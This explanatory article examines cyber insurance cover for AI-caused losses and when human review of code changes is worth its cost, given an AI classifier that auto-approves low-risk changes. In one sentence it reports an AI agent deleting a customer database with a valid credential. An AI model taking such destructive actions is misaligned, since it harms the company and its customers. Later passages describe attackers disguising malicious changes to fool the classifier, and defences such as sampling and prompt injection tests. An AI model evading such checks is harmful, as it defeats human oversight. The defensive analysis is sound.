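Most cyber insurers do not appear to exclude losses just because AI caused them, but they may still not cover an unattended pipeline's mistakes. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* found in August 2026 that insurers were mostly clarifying existing wording instead of adding exclusions. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, similarly reported in December that exclusions for autonomous AI attacks are not yet widespread in cyber policies.

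However, Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) reports that some cyber policies now exclude AI losses or set lower limits for them. FinTech Global's *Why autonomous AI could void your cyber insurance in 2026* cites a survey by the security company Delinea, in which 42% of companies reported AI-related exclusions in their cyber policies. That figure could include narrow exclusions, and the same article says most insurers still cover attacks in which criminals use AI.

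According to the insurance broker Assured (2026), insurers are introducing lower limits for risks such as unauthorised use of a company's AI systems and regulatory fines linked to AI misuse. In an example from Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, a policy with a $5 million limit pays only $500,000 for an AI-related claim.

According to the law firm Fenwick, the US body that drafts standard insurance wording introduced an exclusion for generative AI in January 2026. It applies to general liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage.

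Whether a cyber insurance policy pays may depend on how the loss happened. If an intruder used a backdoor in the login page, the company could probably claim for unauthorised access, which most cyber policies cover. If the company's own agent deleted the customer database with a valid credential, as happened at PocketOS, the loss might not count as an insured event. Insurance for customers' claims against the company could be even harder to get, because its cyber policy may not cover harm that its agent causes to others.

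Human oversight may also affect future insurance cover. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* says insurers are beginning to distinguish supervised AI from fully autonomous systems, and recommends asking whether a named person is accountable for each system. A company should tell its insurer before it removes human approval, and get written confirmation of what the policy covers.

### When a review is worth its cost

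Suppose a review takes 20 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, or about $33. The review is worth doing if the expected loss from skipping it, which is the added probability of a costly failure multiplied by the size of the loss, is more than $33. If skipping review adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the review is worth doing only when the change could cause more than about $3.3 million in damage.

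| Change | Possible loss | Expected loss from skipping review | Is a $33 review worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login code | $5 million | $50 | Yes |
| Help page | $50,000 | $0.50 | No |

If a review costs $33 and prevents a loss in one of every 100,000 changes, it saves money on average only when the possible loss is more than $3.3 million. A company that reviewed 100,000 help-page changes would spend $3.3 million to prevent, on average, one loss of $50,000.

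The value of a review also depends on how many flaws the reviewer catches. Suppose one login change in 5,000 contains a $5 million flaw that the automated checks miss. A reviewer who catches 5% of these flaws prevents one loss per 100,000 changes, which saves an average of $50 per change, as shown in the table. Anthropic's testers stopped roughly 5% of the dangerous commands that its classifier had missed. A careful reviewer who caught half the flaws would save an average of $500 per change.

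Delays can make a review cost more than it is worth. If waiting for approval cost the company another $30 per change, reviewing each change to the login code would cost $63 in total, more than the $50 benefit. But a company that counts only its own losses will review too little, because customers bear some of the harm from a stolen password.

In practice, companies have to guess the probability of a serious loss. Vercel's 671 changes without a revert are consistent with a true revert rate of up to 0.6%, which is 600 times the 1 in 100,000 probability in the example. A company would need about 300,000 unreviewed changes without a serious loss to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of such losses is below 1 in 100,000. At 400 changes a week, that would take more than 14 years.

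### Attackers aim for the changes nobody reads

The calculation also assumes that the probability stays the same when the company stops reviewing a type of change. That is reasonable for accidents but not for attacks. If nobody reads help-page changes, an attacker has a reason to disguise malicious code as an edit to a help page. The possible loss also rises, because an attacker who gets a backdoor in this way could do far more than $50,000 of damage.

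The number of attacks depends mainly on how many attackers try, not on how many honest changes the company merges. Reviewing 100,000 low-risk changes a year would cost $3.3 million. If an attack would cost $5 million, the reviews would have to reduce the yearly chance of one by 66 percentage points to be worth the money. With 5,000 changes, the reviews would cost $165,000, and a reduction of 3.3 points would be enough. A small company may therefore have good reason to keep reviewing everything, while a large one needs cheaper protection.

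Vercel recognises that attackers may target its classifier. It never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors, and the classifier can only return a risk rating, so an attacker cannot make it run commands. Vercel claims that the worst outcome of a successful attack is the approval of "one low-risk PR", but this understates the danger because the attacker would be trying to get a high-risk change labelled as low-risk. The classifier also rates a change as low-risk when it finds no evidence of risk in the code, and an attacker would try not to leave any.

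If people review a random sample of low-risk changes, an attacker risks being caught on any of them. Suppose people review 5% of the 100,000 changes before they merge and recognise half of the malicious ones. This costs $165,000 a year and gives each attack a 2.5% chance of being caught. Someone who made 20 attempts would have about a 40% chance of being caught at least once, but a single attempt would usually succeed. The company must also stop authors from withdrawing a selected change and resubmitting it, or an attacker could keep trying until the system did not select it.

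Sampling also shows how often the classifier makes mistakes. If people found that 50 of the 5,000 sampled changes should have had a high rating, the company could expect about 1,000 such errors among all 100,000. That would be a good reason to tighten the rules even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

A company can also plant harmless imitations of malicious changes, much as Anthropic's security staff do with new AI reviewers, and count how many the system rates as low-risk or approves. Vercel runs three prompt injection tests at every deployment and requires a perfect score. Three tests can show that a known defence still works, but not how the classifier would handle a new attack. Even if a company planted 60 different changes and the system caught them all, it could still miss as many as 5% of similar attacks.

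A new model or new instructions require new tests. Stark says that Ona, which makes tools for coding agents, also requires explicit approval from its head of product design and engineering for such changes.

Vercel's path rules also require a person's approval for every change to protected files, and the company requires the same for changes to 100 files or more. An attacker can still look for an unprotected file to change, so the company should choose protected files by what their code can reach. Choosing them takes care in a repository like Vercel's, which contains both marketing pages and the sign-up process.

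The company can also run its help pages on a separate system with no access to customer data or deployment credentials. An attacker who got a malicious change into a help page could still mislead visitors, but could not use it to read the customer database. The $50,000 estimate would then be more realistic for attacks as well as accidents.
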